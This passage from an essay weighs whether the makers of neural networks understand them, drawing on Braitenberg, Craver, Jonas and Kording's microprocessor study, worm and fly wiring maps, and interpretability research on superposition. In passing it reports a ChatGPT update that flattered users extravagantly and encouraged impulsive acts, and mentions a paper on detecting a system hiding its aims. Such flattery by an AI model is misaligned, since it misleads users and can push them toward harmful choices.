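Someone who trains a network meets these conditions for many facts. If she specified 48 layers, she knows the network has that many. She also knows what score the training procedure was reducing and, if she kept good records, which examples it used. But she didn't plan any particular weight or method of telling cats from dogs. She doesn't even know in Alice's way that the network works, so she has to test it on examples she held back.

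Floridi's earlier article sets a broader test. To know a thing, you must be able to produce and reproduce it, take it apart and reassemble it, improve it and answer questions about it, all "for the right reasons". The makers of a network can produce, reproduce and usually improve it, but they have much more trouble taking it apart in a way that answers questions.

### Downhill invention, uphill analysis

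In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined building a series of small carts. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and a motor on each rear wheel. The brighter the light on a sensor, the faster the motor wired to it runs. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the cart swerves away. If the builder crosses the wires, the cart swings towards the lamp and speeds into it. Someone who couldn't see the wires might say that the first cart was afraid of the lamp and the second was attacking it.

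Braitenberg drew a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" from these carts. According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's page about simulating the carts, the law means that building something that behaves in a certain way is much easier than working out its insides from its behaviour. Braitenberg gives two reasons in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. Many different mechanisms can behave identically, so nobody can be sure which one is in a box without opening it. A builder can also work directly from parts to behaviour, while an analyst has to search for a way from the behaviour back to the parts.

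Braitenberg's law depends on the builder having chosen the wiring. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex quote his remark that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". The maker of a trained network could say that only loosely, since she didn't choose its wiring.

Training makes invention even easier than Braitenberg described, because the maker doesn't have to think of a mechanism at all. But to explain how the network works, she has to do the same difficult analysis as everyone else, with the one advantage that she can look inside it.

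Braitenberg anticipated this in a later chapter, where he imagines builders who put many carts on a table and keep copying whichever ones have not yet fallen off. They work in a hurry and make mistakes, some of which are improvements. After a while the table holds carts that are good at staying on it, and the builders cannot say why.

### "We designed and built them"

*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that the people who build neural networks know how the networks work. Mysterianism is the view that people cannot understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues think it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say the same of a machine. They argue that we know the mechanistic structure of neural networks "because we designed and built them", and that we also know what the networks are for and what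 mathematical function they are supposed to approximate.

Networks can surprise their makers, but Guest and colleagues say that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways that people can't predict or control. Nobody can forecast for long how a pendulum hung from the end of another will swing, but the equations of motion are in mechanics textbooks and physicists don't call the motion a mystery. Guest and colleagues suspect that talk of mystery survives because it helps to sell AI.

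They also compare a network with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities. Logistic regression does much the same arithmetic as a single artificial neuron, so they ask why we don't understand thousands of neurons if we understand one.

They are right that unpredictability alone doesn't show ignorance of a mechanism, and that a company that calls its product unfathomable may be advertising it. But their list of what we know leaves something out, as a small example shows.

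Suppose someone trains a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, using all 10,000 possible sums, until it makes no mistakes. The network may have stored 10,000 separate answers, or it may add the units, carry the one if needed and add the tens. Either way, it has the same architecture, purpose and target function, which cover everything on Guest and colleagues' list, and it gives the same answers. But if she had used only half the sums for training, a network that stored answers would get most of the other 5,000 wrong, while one that added digit by digit would get them right.

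She doesn't know the steps between question and answer, which are Marr's algorithmic level. The facts that Guest and colleagues list rule out some algorithms but leave more than one possible.

The comparison with logistic regression fails for a similar reason. One neuron can only weigh up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. It can't, for example, report whether exactly one of two switches is on. Three neurons can. Write *a* and *b* for the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

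- The first neuron outputs 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 1.
- The second outputs 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 2.
- The third subtracts the second output from the first, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 1.

If both switches are on, the first two neurons both output 1, the difference is 0, and the third correctly outputs 0. Each neuron is as simple as before, and the new ability comes from how they are connected. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network of such neurons can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Someone who fully understands one neuron therefore knows very little about which function a particular network computes, or by what steps.

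Guest and colleagues concede that we don't understand the data a network stores in compressed form, which they compare to the contents of a database. But a database keeps its records separate from the program that searches them, and somebody wrote that program. In a network, the same weights hold the information and determine what the network does with it, so if we don't understand what is stored there, we don't understand the procedure either.

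Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand", which Guest and colleagues rightly say has no technical meaning in these debates. If knowing the parts and the purpose is enough, the people who build neural networks understand them. But by that standard, anyone who knows how a nerve cell fires and that the visual system is for seeing understands vision, and neuroscientists usually require more than that.

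### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from much the same facts and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students can learn to understand those lines. They can inspect all of the trained network's millions of weights, but they write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

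Lillicrap and Kording explain this by how far a description can be shortened before it stops working. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, but however many rules a book contains, the ones it omits still matter. Networks that recognize photographs seem to be more like Go. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily shrink these networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the small versions were no easier to understand than the large ones.

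Lillicrap and Kording think trained systems are hard to explain because of how much they have to learn about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system with this kind of knowledge about thousands of kinds of object has to store a great many separate facts.

A language model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If its training script has 3,000 lines of 40 characters, or 120,000 bytes, the weights take up more than 500,000 times as much space as the script. At 50 lines per page, the script would fill 60 pages, which a competent engineer could read in a few days. The weights would fill 32 million pages at 1,000 weights per page.

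In one sense the recipe still describes the model completely, because anyone with the same script, data, random starting numbers and sufficiently similar hardware could run it and get the same weights. But the recipe includes the data, which makes it long. If the makers train the model on 10 trillion fragments of text, at about four bytes each, the text takes up 40 terabytes, 625 times as much space as the weights.

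Hobbes's geometer could also work out the consequences of what he had done. For the language model, a common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations for each weight and each fragment of text:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

No person could follow that many steps, and even someone who did would have the 32 million pages without an explanation of them.

Brains also develop from instructions much shorter than a full description of the result. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that human DNA holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits of information, or 750 megabytes. Much of it is redundant, and most genes probably have nothing specific to do with the brain. An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. Recording each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, over 130,000 times the size of the genome. Much of the difference must come from experience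 and from the accidents of growth. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn, since the rules for that may be short enough to understand.

In this respect a trained network is more like a brain than a bridge. People understand the process that produced the network much better than the one that produced the brain, because they designed it. But understanding that process doesn't by itself explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

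The argument from compression suggests that no short description will do everything the network does, but some parts of the network may still be explainable. Nobody can summarize an encyclopedia in a page without losing most of its facts, but one sentence is enough to explain that its entries are in alphabetical order. Similarly, a network that stores millions of facts about the world could have a fairly simple way of retrieving them.

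Physicists manage something similar with a gas, which they describe by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for brains, because gas molecules are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of events going back to birth. They don't rule out success with artificial networks, which they say would look like a language in which people could write a powerful network directly, without training it. The AI agents that recently set a tractor controller's weights directly did this for one small task, which is much easier than writing a language model that way.

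### A circuit of a hundred cells

Small systems can be hard to explain too. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit that he couldn't explain, even though it could use only 100 cells.

Thompson used a chip whose cells and connections can be rearranged by loading a string of bits. He confined his circuits to a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell had 18 bits of settings, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. He wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. This is awkward for the chip because its cells react in billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second per cycle. An engineer would normally supply a clock to time the tones against, but Thompson left it out.

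Thompson began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played the two tones and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between them. It then combined and randomly altered the better strings to make the next 50. After several thousand generations, he had a circuit that told the tones apart almost perfectly.

To find out how it worked, he held each cell's output constant and checked whether the circuit still did its job. Fewer than 40 of the 100 cells mattered. A few of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit got worse when he held them constant. They presumably influenced their neighbours by a physical route not shown in the wiring diagram, such as the shared power supply. The circuit also worked less well when he loaded the same bits into a different part of the same chip, and it was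 sensitive to temperature.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out how loops in the circuit amplified a tiny effect and turned it into a clean output. They ruled out most of the candidates for the tiny effect but still couldn't identify it.

By the definitions used here, this is a trained system, although a form of selection produced it. Thompson knew everything that Guest and colleagues list. He knew the chip's layout and the circuit's purpose, had written the scoring rule, and could read all 1,800 bits. But he lacked a reason for each part to be there. An engineer who designs a circuit tries to keep the cells from affecting each other except through the wires, partly so that people can understand it, but Thompson's scoring rule did not reward this.

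An ordinary neural network has vastly more parts than Thompson's circuit, but it is easier to study in one respect, because we have a complete list of those parts. The network runs as digital arithmetic, so one neuron can affect another only through the connections in the program, and moving the weights to another chip makes almost no difference.

### What the recipe does explain

Knowing how makers trained a network still explains a lot about it. A language model can produce a fluent falsehood because its training score rewards likely words, whether or not they are true. The data explains why a model has no information about events after a certain date, or writes poorly in a language that few of its documents used. Technical choices can also explain odd failures. Language models long had trouble counting the letters in a word, largely because their makers feed them text in fragments of several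 letters rather than one letter at a time.

Knowing the training process also allows some predictions. Before training a language model, its makers can often forecast its average error from its size and the amount of training text. Lillicrap and Kording add that the learning rule, architecture and loss function are far more useful than the finished weights for changing a network or building one for a new task.

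We explain people in much the same way. If we know that a woman grew up in Glasgow, we know why she has a Glasgow accent and how she will probably sound tomorrow, but not how her brain controls her tongue.

The makers of a network can, however, keep a complete list of everything it was trained on and every correction it received, along with the exact rule that turned each correction into a change in the weights. No airline could obtain such a record for a pilot. Because the makers ran the training, it is reasonable to ask them for this record. Maker's knowledge therefore supports a stricter demand on machines than on pilots, but only for an account of the training.

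An account of the training process can leave open the most important question, which is what the network learned. Suppose a company trains a network to spot skin cancer in photographs, and doctors often placed a ruler beside the moles that worried them. The training record can reveal this if somebody checks. But a network that had learned to recognise tumours and one that had learned to recognise rulers could both score well on those photographs, and the record would be the same for either. To find out which they have, the makers must cover the rulers and test the network again, or find the part of it that responds to rulers.

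## How much explanation does neuroscience demand of a brain, and how much does it have?

People who think it unfair to demand an explanation of a neural network often point out, mostly correctly, that nobody has one for a brain. But neuroscientists, and the philosophers who study their work, have fairly strict standards for what an explanation of a brain would have to contain, and they haven't lowered those standards despite decades of failing to meet them.

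### What counts as an explanation

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the best-known account of mechanistic explanation, the philosopher Carl Craver argued that such an explanation must describe the parts the brain really uses. A model that could produce the same behaviour as a brain only shows how the brain might work, and a diagram with boxes labelled "memory" and "processing" is a sketch until somebody finds out what the boxes stand for in the brain.

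Craver also proposed a test of whether a part belongs in the explanation. Experimenters should be able to change the behaviour by interfering with the part, and to change the part's activity by prompting the behaviour. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, passes this test for memorising a list of words. Damage to it makes new words hard to retain, and it becomes more active during memorising. The heart fails because, although stopping it would end the memorising, memorising words barely changes the heartbeat.

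One of Craver's main examples is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predicted the shape and speed of the impulse very accurately. One of them describes how easily potassium passes through the cell's membrane:

*g* = *g*ₘₐₓ × *n*⁴

Here *g*ₘₐₓ is the membrane's maximum potassium conductance, and *n* is a number between 0 and 1 that changes gradually with the voltage. When *n* is 0.5, the conductance is one sixteenth of its maximum. Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power because it fitted their measurements. They noticed that the fourth power would make sense if four particles had to be in position before potassium could pass, but they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this. Decades later, biologists found that potassium passes through channels built from four protein subunits around a pore. The discovery did not improve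 the equation's predictions, but in Craver's view only the discovery explained why the conductance changes.

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver made this a requirement for models. A model explains only if its variables correspond to parts of the brain's mechanism or to what those parts do, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. Models may simplify and leave things out, but a model with no such correspondence only describes the behaviour, however well it predicts. By this standard, a formula that predicts a language model's average error from its size doesn't explain how the model works.

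### Explanations without parts

Kaplan and Craver were arguing against admirers of a model of finger-wagging. If you wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, your fingers will suddenly switch to mirroring each other. If they start out mirrored, they stay that way. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz captured this in one equation for φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

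dφ/d*t* = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

The value of φ is 0 in mirrored movement and 180° in parallel movement. A pattern lasts only if small disturbances to it die away. Near 0 they shrink at a rate of *a* + 4*b*, which is always positive, so mirrored movement is always stable. Near 180° they shrink at a rate of 4*b* − *a*, which is positive only while *b* is more than a quarter of *a*. If *b* falls relative to *a* as the fingers speed up, parallel movement eventually becomes unstable and the fingers switch to the mirrored pattern. The equation also implies that parallel movement becomes more erratic shortly before the switch, which experimenters later observed.

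Nothing in the brain or the hand corresponds to *a* or *b*, so Kaplan and Craver denied that the equation explains the switch. Anthony Chemero and other defenders of dynamical explanations reply that it tells us when the switch will happen and what would have happened at another speed, which is a large part of what people want from an explanation. They can also point to experiments in which two people sat side by side, each swinging a leg and watching the other's. A similar switch occurred as they sped up, though no nerve connected their legs. A list of the parts of one nervous system would miss what these cases have in common. (It would be more use than the equation, however, to a doctor whose patient's fingers never switched.)

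Other philosophers defend explanations based on what a group of cells is for. When many cells in the visual cortex respond to a striped pattern, they record its position and the width of its stripes about as precisely as it is mathematically possible to record both at once. Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that this precision helps explain why the cells respond as they do, even though the explanation identifies no mechanism.

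Chirimuuta is less hopeful about using trained networks as models of the brain. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, describe her main comparison, which is between two ways of estimating a monkey's arm movements from activity in its motor cortex. Scientists can easily follow a simple method from 1986, although it rests on assumptions they know to be false. A trained network from 2012 is more accurate, but its equations are too long and tangled for anyone to follow. Chirimuuta concludes that neuroscientists have to trade understanding for prediction. Crook and Kästner reply that neuroscientists are trying to understand the brain, not the model, and that they can learn about the brain even from an opaque model once someone has analysed it.

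Crook and Kästner think people grasp a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it, and control it or at least describe how to. This standard is more forgiving than Kaplan and Craver's because it allows for degrees. It is still demanding, since someone who knows only that a brain performs well can do little more than predict that it will continue to.

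Most neuroscientists don't spell out what they are aiming for. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks it is usually a simplified story about how a system transforms information, which is close to Marr's algorithmic level. One such story is that successive visual areas "untangle" images, grouping different views of one object together and separating them from views of other objects. Lindsay worries that such stories are too easy to find, and quotes Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". She wants researchers to test each story with further experiments.

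### The worm, the fly and the mouse

In 1986, John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They traced the 302 neurons of its usual form through electron microscope photographs of thousands of very thin slices. The diagram was not enough to explain the worm's nervous system.

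The diagram has helped explain some of the worm's behaviour. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it and a laser that killed chosen cells to work out how the worm escapes a gentle touch. Touch-sensitive cells near the head connect to neurons that drive the worm backwards, and those near the tail connect to neurons that drive it forwards. When the researchers killed the right cells, the worm stopped responding. They knew the parts, what each did and how the parts were organised, so their explanation is mechanistic by Craver's definition.

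Forty years after White and colleagues published the diagram, nobody can use it to predict what the whole worm will do. It records which neurons connect, but not how strong most of the connections are, or whether they excite or inhibit the next cell. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to. In a 2023 study, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and watched the others respond. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often spread differently from what the wiring suggested, partly because of the drifting chemicals. Adrian Thompson had a similar problem with his evolved circuit, in which some cells affected the output although no wire connected them to it.

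The fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. When they switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, the activity spread to neurons that real flies need to start feeding. This was impressive for such a crude model, but it covered only feeding and grooming, and a fly also navigates, courts, fights and learns.

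When Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, they knew the wiring but not the strengths of the connections or the properties of individual cells. They set these unknown values by training the simulated network to detect motion. The simulated cells then behaved much like the real ones measured in 26 earlier studies. One of the best uses of a wiring map therefore relied on the same kind of training that people blame for making artificial networks opaque.

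Neuroscientists have done better when they had a theory before they had a wiring map. In the 1990s theorists proposed that an animal could track which way it was facing with a ring of neurons, in which a patch of activity would move around the ring as the animal turned. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched a patch of activity do this in a ring-shaped part of the fly's brain, and later wiring maps revealed the kind of connections the theory required. Someone with only the map would have had to pick out that circuit from all the others and guess its function.

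Researchers have detailed maps of only small pieces of the mouse brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, very roughly a five-hundredth of the brain. It contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. Before slicing the tissue, the team had recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a cell responded to with what it was connected to. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect than expected from their positions alone. This is a discovery about how the cortex is wired, but it is far from an explanation of how a mouse recognises anything.

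### A chip that played Donkey Kong

When neuroscientists fail to explain a brain, they can say they need more data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this excuse on a system for which they had all the data and already knew the right answer. The system was the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced every connection between its 3,510 transistors. They then used the resulting map to build a simulation exact enough to run the console's original games.

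Engineering students learn a hierarchical description of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out. One of these circuits is an adder, made of smaller adders that each handle one binary digit. The smaller adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience's standard methods would recover anything like this description.

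The researchers used three games in place of an animal's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the researchers studied the chip while it started each one. First they copied the experiments in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

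Some transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong, but they weren't designed for it, since the game came out six years after the chip. They belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and Donkey Kong happened to need them at a moment when the other games didn't. A careless researcher might still conclude that they were "Donkey Kong transistors". They would pass Craver's test, since removing one stops the game and running the game makes it switch on and off. They are therefore parts of the mechanism, but the experiment doesn't show what they do.

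The other analyses gave similarly misleading results. Neuroscientists often measure how a cell's firing depends on what an animal sees, so Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more at particular levels of brightness, but the researchers knew that these had no direct role in setting it. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, as some brain recordings do, they found rhythms much like those in brains, which in the chip are by-products of the computation. The combined pattern of 64 transistors showed that they did not work independently, although most pairs had hardly any correlation, which might suggest that they did.

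Some findings were correct. One statistical method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, though, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. A researcher studying an unknown machine would be pleased to discover these facts, but they would not explain how it adds two numbers.

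The methods failed even though the simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording partly blame the games, since starting one uses many of the chip's functions at once. If they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, removing transistors might have revealed more. The methods also didn't capture how small circuits combine into larger ones, and some assumed proportional relationships that transistors don't follow. The researchers had also deliberately analysed the chip without a hypothesis. They think someone who understood binary arithmetic and could control the inputs to a small region might well find an adder by looking for one.

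"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" was inspired by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether someone in his field could fix a radio. He imagined biologists firing metal particles at many identical radios and recording which damaged parts went with which faults. For Lazebnik, understanding a system meant being able to repair it. An engineer with a circuit diagram can repair a radio, but a long list of the transistors that stop Donkey Kong from running when disabled wouldn't help anyone to repair the microprocessor.

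### Are chips too unlike brains?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience loved it and others told him he was attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip does the same thing every time, whereas a brain's responses vary. Brains have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and they rewire themselves as they learn. A chip can run any program, but in a brain "the software is the hardware". Sejnowski also pointed out that evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications, so he saw no reason to expect the same methods to work on both.

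Jonas and Kording anticipated most of this. They argued that the differences should mostly make the chip easier to study, since it has only one type of transistor, no randomness and no part the experimenters can't reach. A method that fails on such a system is unlikely to work on one with noise and spare circuits.

A better objection is that brains are more specialised than the 6502. The chip uses the same adder for every game, but some brain regions are largely devoted to one kind of task, such as recognising faces, so damage to them can reveal more than the loss of a transistor. Jonas and Kording admit that a mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip, and that killing a single neuron in a worm can clearly change its behaviour. Chalfie's work on touch also shows that removing cells can lead to an explanation when the behaviour is simple and the wiring is known. The experiment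 therefore doesn't prove that neuroscience's methods fail on brains, but it does show that they can produce convincing, brain-like results without revealing how a system works, so such results on a real brain aren't evidence of understanding.

Lindsay suggests testing the methods on artificial neural networks instead. Their units add up weighted inputs, much as nerve cells do, and some networks trained to recognise objects predict activity in the visual cortex quite well. Sejnowski's remark about software also applies to the networks' weights. Researchers can record every unit, change any connection and intervene during training, which they can't do with a worm.

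In Lindsay's test, researchers would use a standard neuroscience method to form a hypothesis about how a network does its task. They would then use the hypothesis to predict the result of a new experiment, and run it. Unlike Jonas and Kording, they wouldn't know the right answer beforehand. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because people who know the answer can steer a method towards it without realising. But when a method fails, nobody can be sure whether the method is bad or the network has no simple explanation. Jonas and Kording's chip avoids that problem, so the two tests complement each other.

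For decades, neuroscientists took a neuron's strong response to one kind of stimulus as a sign that it was important for processing that stimulus. Work on artificial networks has cast doubt on this inference. Lindsay reports that such selectivity matters much less in these networks than neuroscientists had assumed, and is sometimes associated with worse performance.

People who study artificial networks can also learn from neuroscience's mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. When a scan covers thousands of tiny regions, some will appear to respond by chance unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

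### Should networks face only the standard brains meet?

Neuroscientists can explain so little that it may seem unreasonable to ask more of people who study artificial networks. In *Epistemic opacity*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Cape Town, Schoeman (2025) argues that opacity looks like a defect only because engineers treat networks purely as tools. If we think of networks as relatives of the brain, Schoeman suggests, opacity may be a normal feature of complex systems and not a problem. This might well explain why networks are opaque, but it doesn't show that their opacity is harmless. Crashes are also a normal feature of complex software, and people still try to prevent them.

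The 2026 position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* extends the parity argument. The paper, which appears on the website of Phongsakon Mark Konrad, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that no science has a full mechanistic account of anything as complex as a brain, so demanding one for AI "reflects human exceptionalism, not scientific reasoning". It also cites similarities between brains and language models, including a correlation of 0.79 in next-word prediction, as a reason to judge both by shared standards. That is weak support, because two systems can predict the same words by different methods.

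The paper proposes a Predictive Understanding Benchmark instead. Researchers would forecast what a model would do, using any method, whether it examined the model's activations or only its behaviour. They would compete in four settings of increasing difficulty, the hardest of which would test whether a method that worked on one model also worked on another. In a pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, one method made its forecasts by applying a simple formula to the model's activations. On questions unlike those used to fit the formula, it scored 0.501, which the paper describes as chance. Forecasts based on features of the model's behaviour scored 0.104.

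These are Brier scores, which measure the error of forecasts, so lower is better. In the usual form for yes-or-no events, the score for each forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. Glenn Brier's original form of 1950 adds up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score:

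(*p* − *o*)² + ((1 − *p*) − (1 − *o*))² = 2(*p* − *o*)²

In the original form, always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. The paper's summary doesn't specify the form, but calling 0.501 "chance" makes most sense with the original. The other possibility is that the scores use the usual form and the formula was almost certain every time but wrong about half the time. It would then have done twice as badly as always forecasting 50%.

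The 0.104 is also hard to judge without knowing how often the event occurred. If it occurred 12% of the time, a forecaster who knew only that rate and answered 12% to every question would get about 0.106 in the usual form of the score. A score of 0.104 would then show almost no insight into the model.

A bigger problem is that the benchmark measures prediction, and good predictions don't always come from understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes this point about both people and machines, and adds that where accuracy is the main pressure, we should expect accurate systems that nobody can explain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives an example of what prediction alone would miss. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, and proposed that the brain builds complex features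 out of simple ones. That idea spread to research on other senses and inspired a successful design for artificial networks. The benchmark's test of whether a method transfers to other models is a sensible attempt to reward this sort of insight, but a method could pass it merely because the models have similar tendencies.

The argument in the position paper also conflates two standards. Neuroscientists require something close to a mechanism before they say they understand how a brain does something. Airlines and hospitals employ people with much less explanation of how their brains work, and rely on other evidence. Nobody has met the neuroscientists' standard for a whole brain, but that failure doesn't lower the standard, just as doctors' inability to cure most cases of pancreatic cancer doesn't lower the standard for a good treatment. Scientists who want a mechanistic explanation of a network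 want the kind of explanation neuroscientists want for brains, so they aren't applying a double standard.

The comparison with people is a stronger objection to requiring such an explanation before a network can be used. Even so, people face more than a test of their behaviour. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026), a more moderate paper, points out that society requires surgeons to train, pass examinations and practise under supervision, monitors their results, lets patients sue, and can take away their licences. Konrad and colleagues want AI systems to face comparable controls for each particular use. They think evidence about mechanisms is useful, and may be the best way to detect a system that is hiding its aims, but they don't think it should decide whether a system goes into use. They also cite a medical study by Basu and colleagues in which signs of a hazard were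 easier to detect in a model's activations than in its answers, with a gap of 53 percentage points. The researchers could find the information inside the model but couldn't reliably get the model to act on it.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook draw nearly the opposite lesson from the life sciences. They argue that safety requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole, and that AI researchers should look for its mechanisms with the strategies biologists already use. It is encouraging that researchers explained the worm's touch response and the fly's sense of direction without explaining the entire animal. A regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation on that scale, for instance of one dangerous ability, but demanding an explanation of the whole mechanism would amount to a ban.

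How much more a regulator could ask of engineered systems depends on why neuroscientists have fallen short. Part of the reason is that they can't record every cell, measure every connection or run the same brain twice. People who study artificial networks don't have those limits, so what neuroscientists have achieved is a poor guide to what they can achieve. But Jonas and Kording didn't have those limits with their chip either, and they still couldn't find the adder.

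## Does full access to a network justify a stricter test?

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, but they have nothing like that access to a brain. According to the access argument, this entitles us to ask for a fuller explanation of the network. Unlike the argument from maker's knowledge, this argument doesn't depend on who built the network, because someone who downloads a published model can examine it as closely as the people who trained it can.

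Full access to a network justifies demanding an explanation only if such access tends to lead to one. Patients can reasonably expect a hospital with an X-ray machine to use it, but they can't blame the radiologist for missing a disease that X-rays don't show. Jonas and Kording had complete access to the microprocessor they studied, yet learned little about how it worked. People who study neural networks have done better, though they still can't explain most of what a large model does.

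### What experimenters can do to a network

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compared the study of neural networks with the study of brains in a 2021 note called *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and the recordings are noisy. Someone studying a network can record every neuron for as many inputs as she likes and have the results in seconds. She has the whole wiring diagram and the strength of every connection, while the wiring maps of the worm and the fly mostly lack those strengths. She can switch off any neuron, or have a computer adjust an image until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. Researchers in different cities can study exactly the same network, whereas no two mice have the same brain.

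Brains are easier to study than artificial networks in some ways. Cells that work together often sit close together, so anatomy gives neuroscientists a place to start. The order of neurons within a layer of a typical artificial network is arbitrary, and an engineer could shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the network's output. Biologists can also compare related species, and they know that an animal has to find food and avoid being eaten. The worm whose wiring White and colleagues published in 1986 is much the same today, while a company may replace a language model within months.

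Being able to try any input is also of limited use, because testers can try only a negligible share of the possible inputs. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 fragments of text, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 100 fragments long. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter its users extravagantly and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI had tested the update but learned of the problem from users' reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks many of the risks of AI come from opacity and would be much easier to deal with if people could interpret the models.

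### Splitting activations into features

Studying a network one neuron at a time, by noting what each responds to, worked poorly at first because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a pattern across several neurons, and that the patterns overlap.

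Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three topics. It could give each topic its own pattern of activations:

- law: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- football: (−0.5, −0.87)

When a text produces the activations (−1, 1.74), the cooking pattern is present at strength 2. Someone who watched only the first neuron would see it go negative for both cooking and football and wonder what the two topics had in common.

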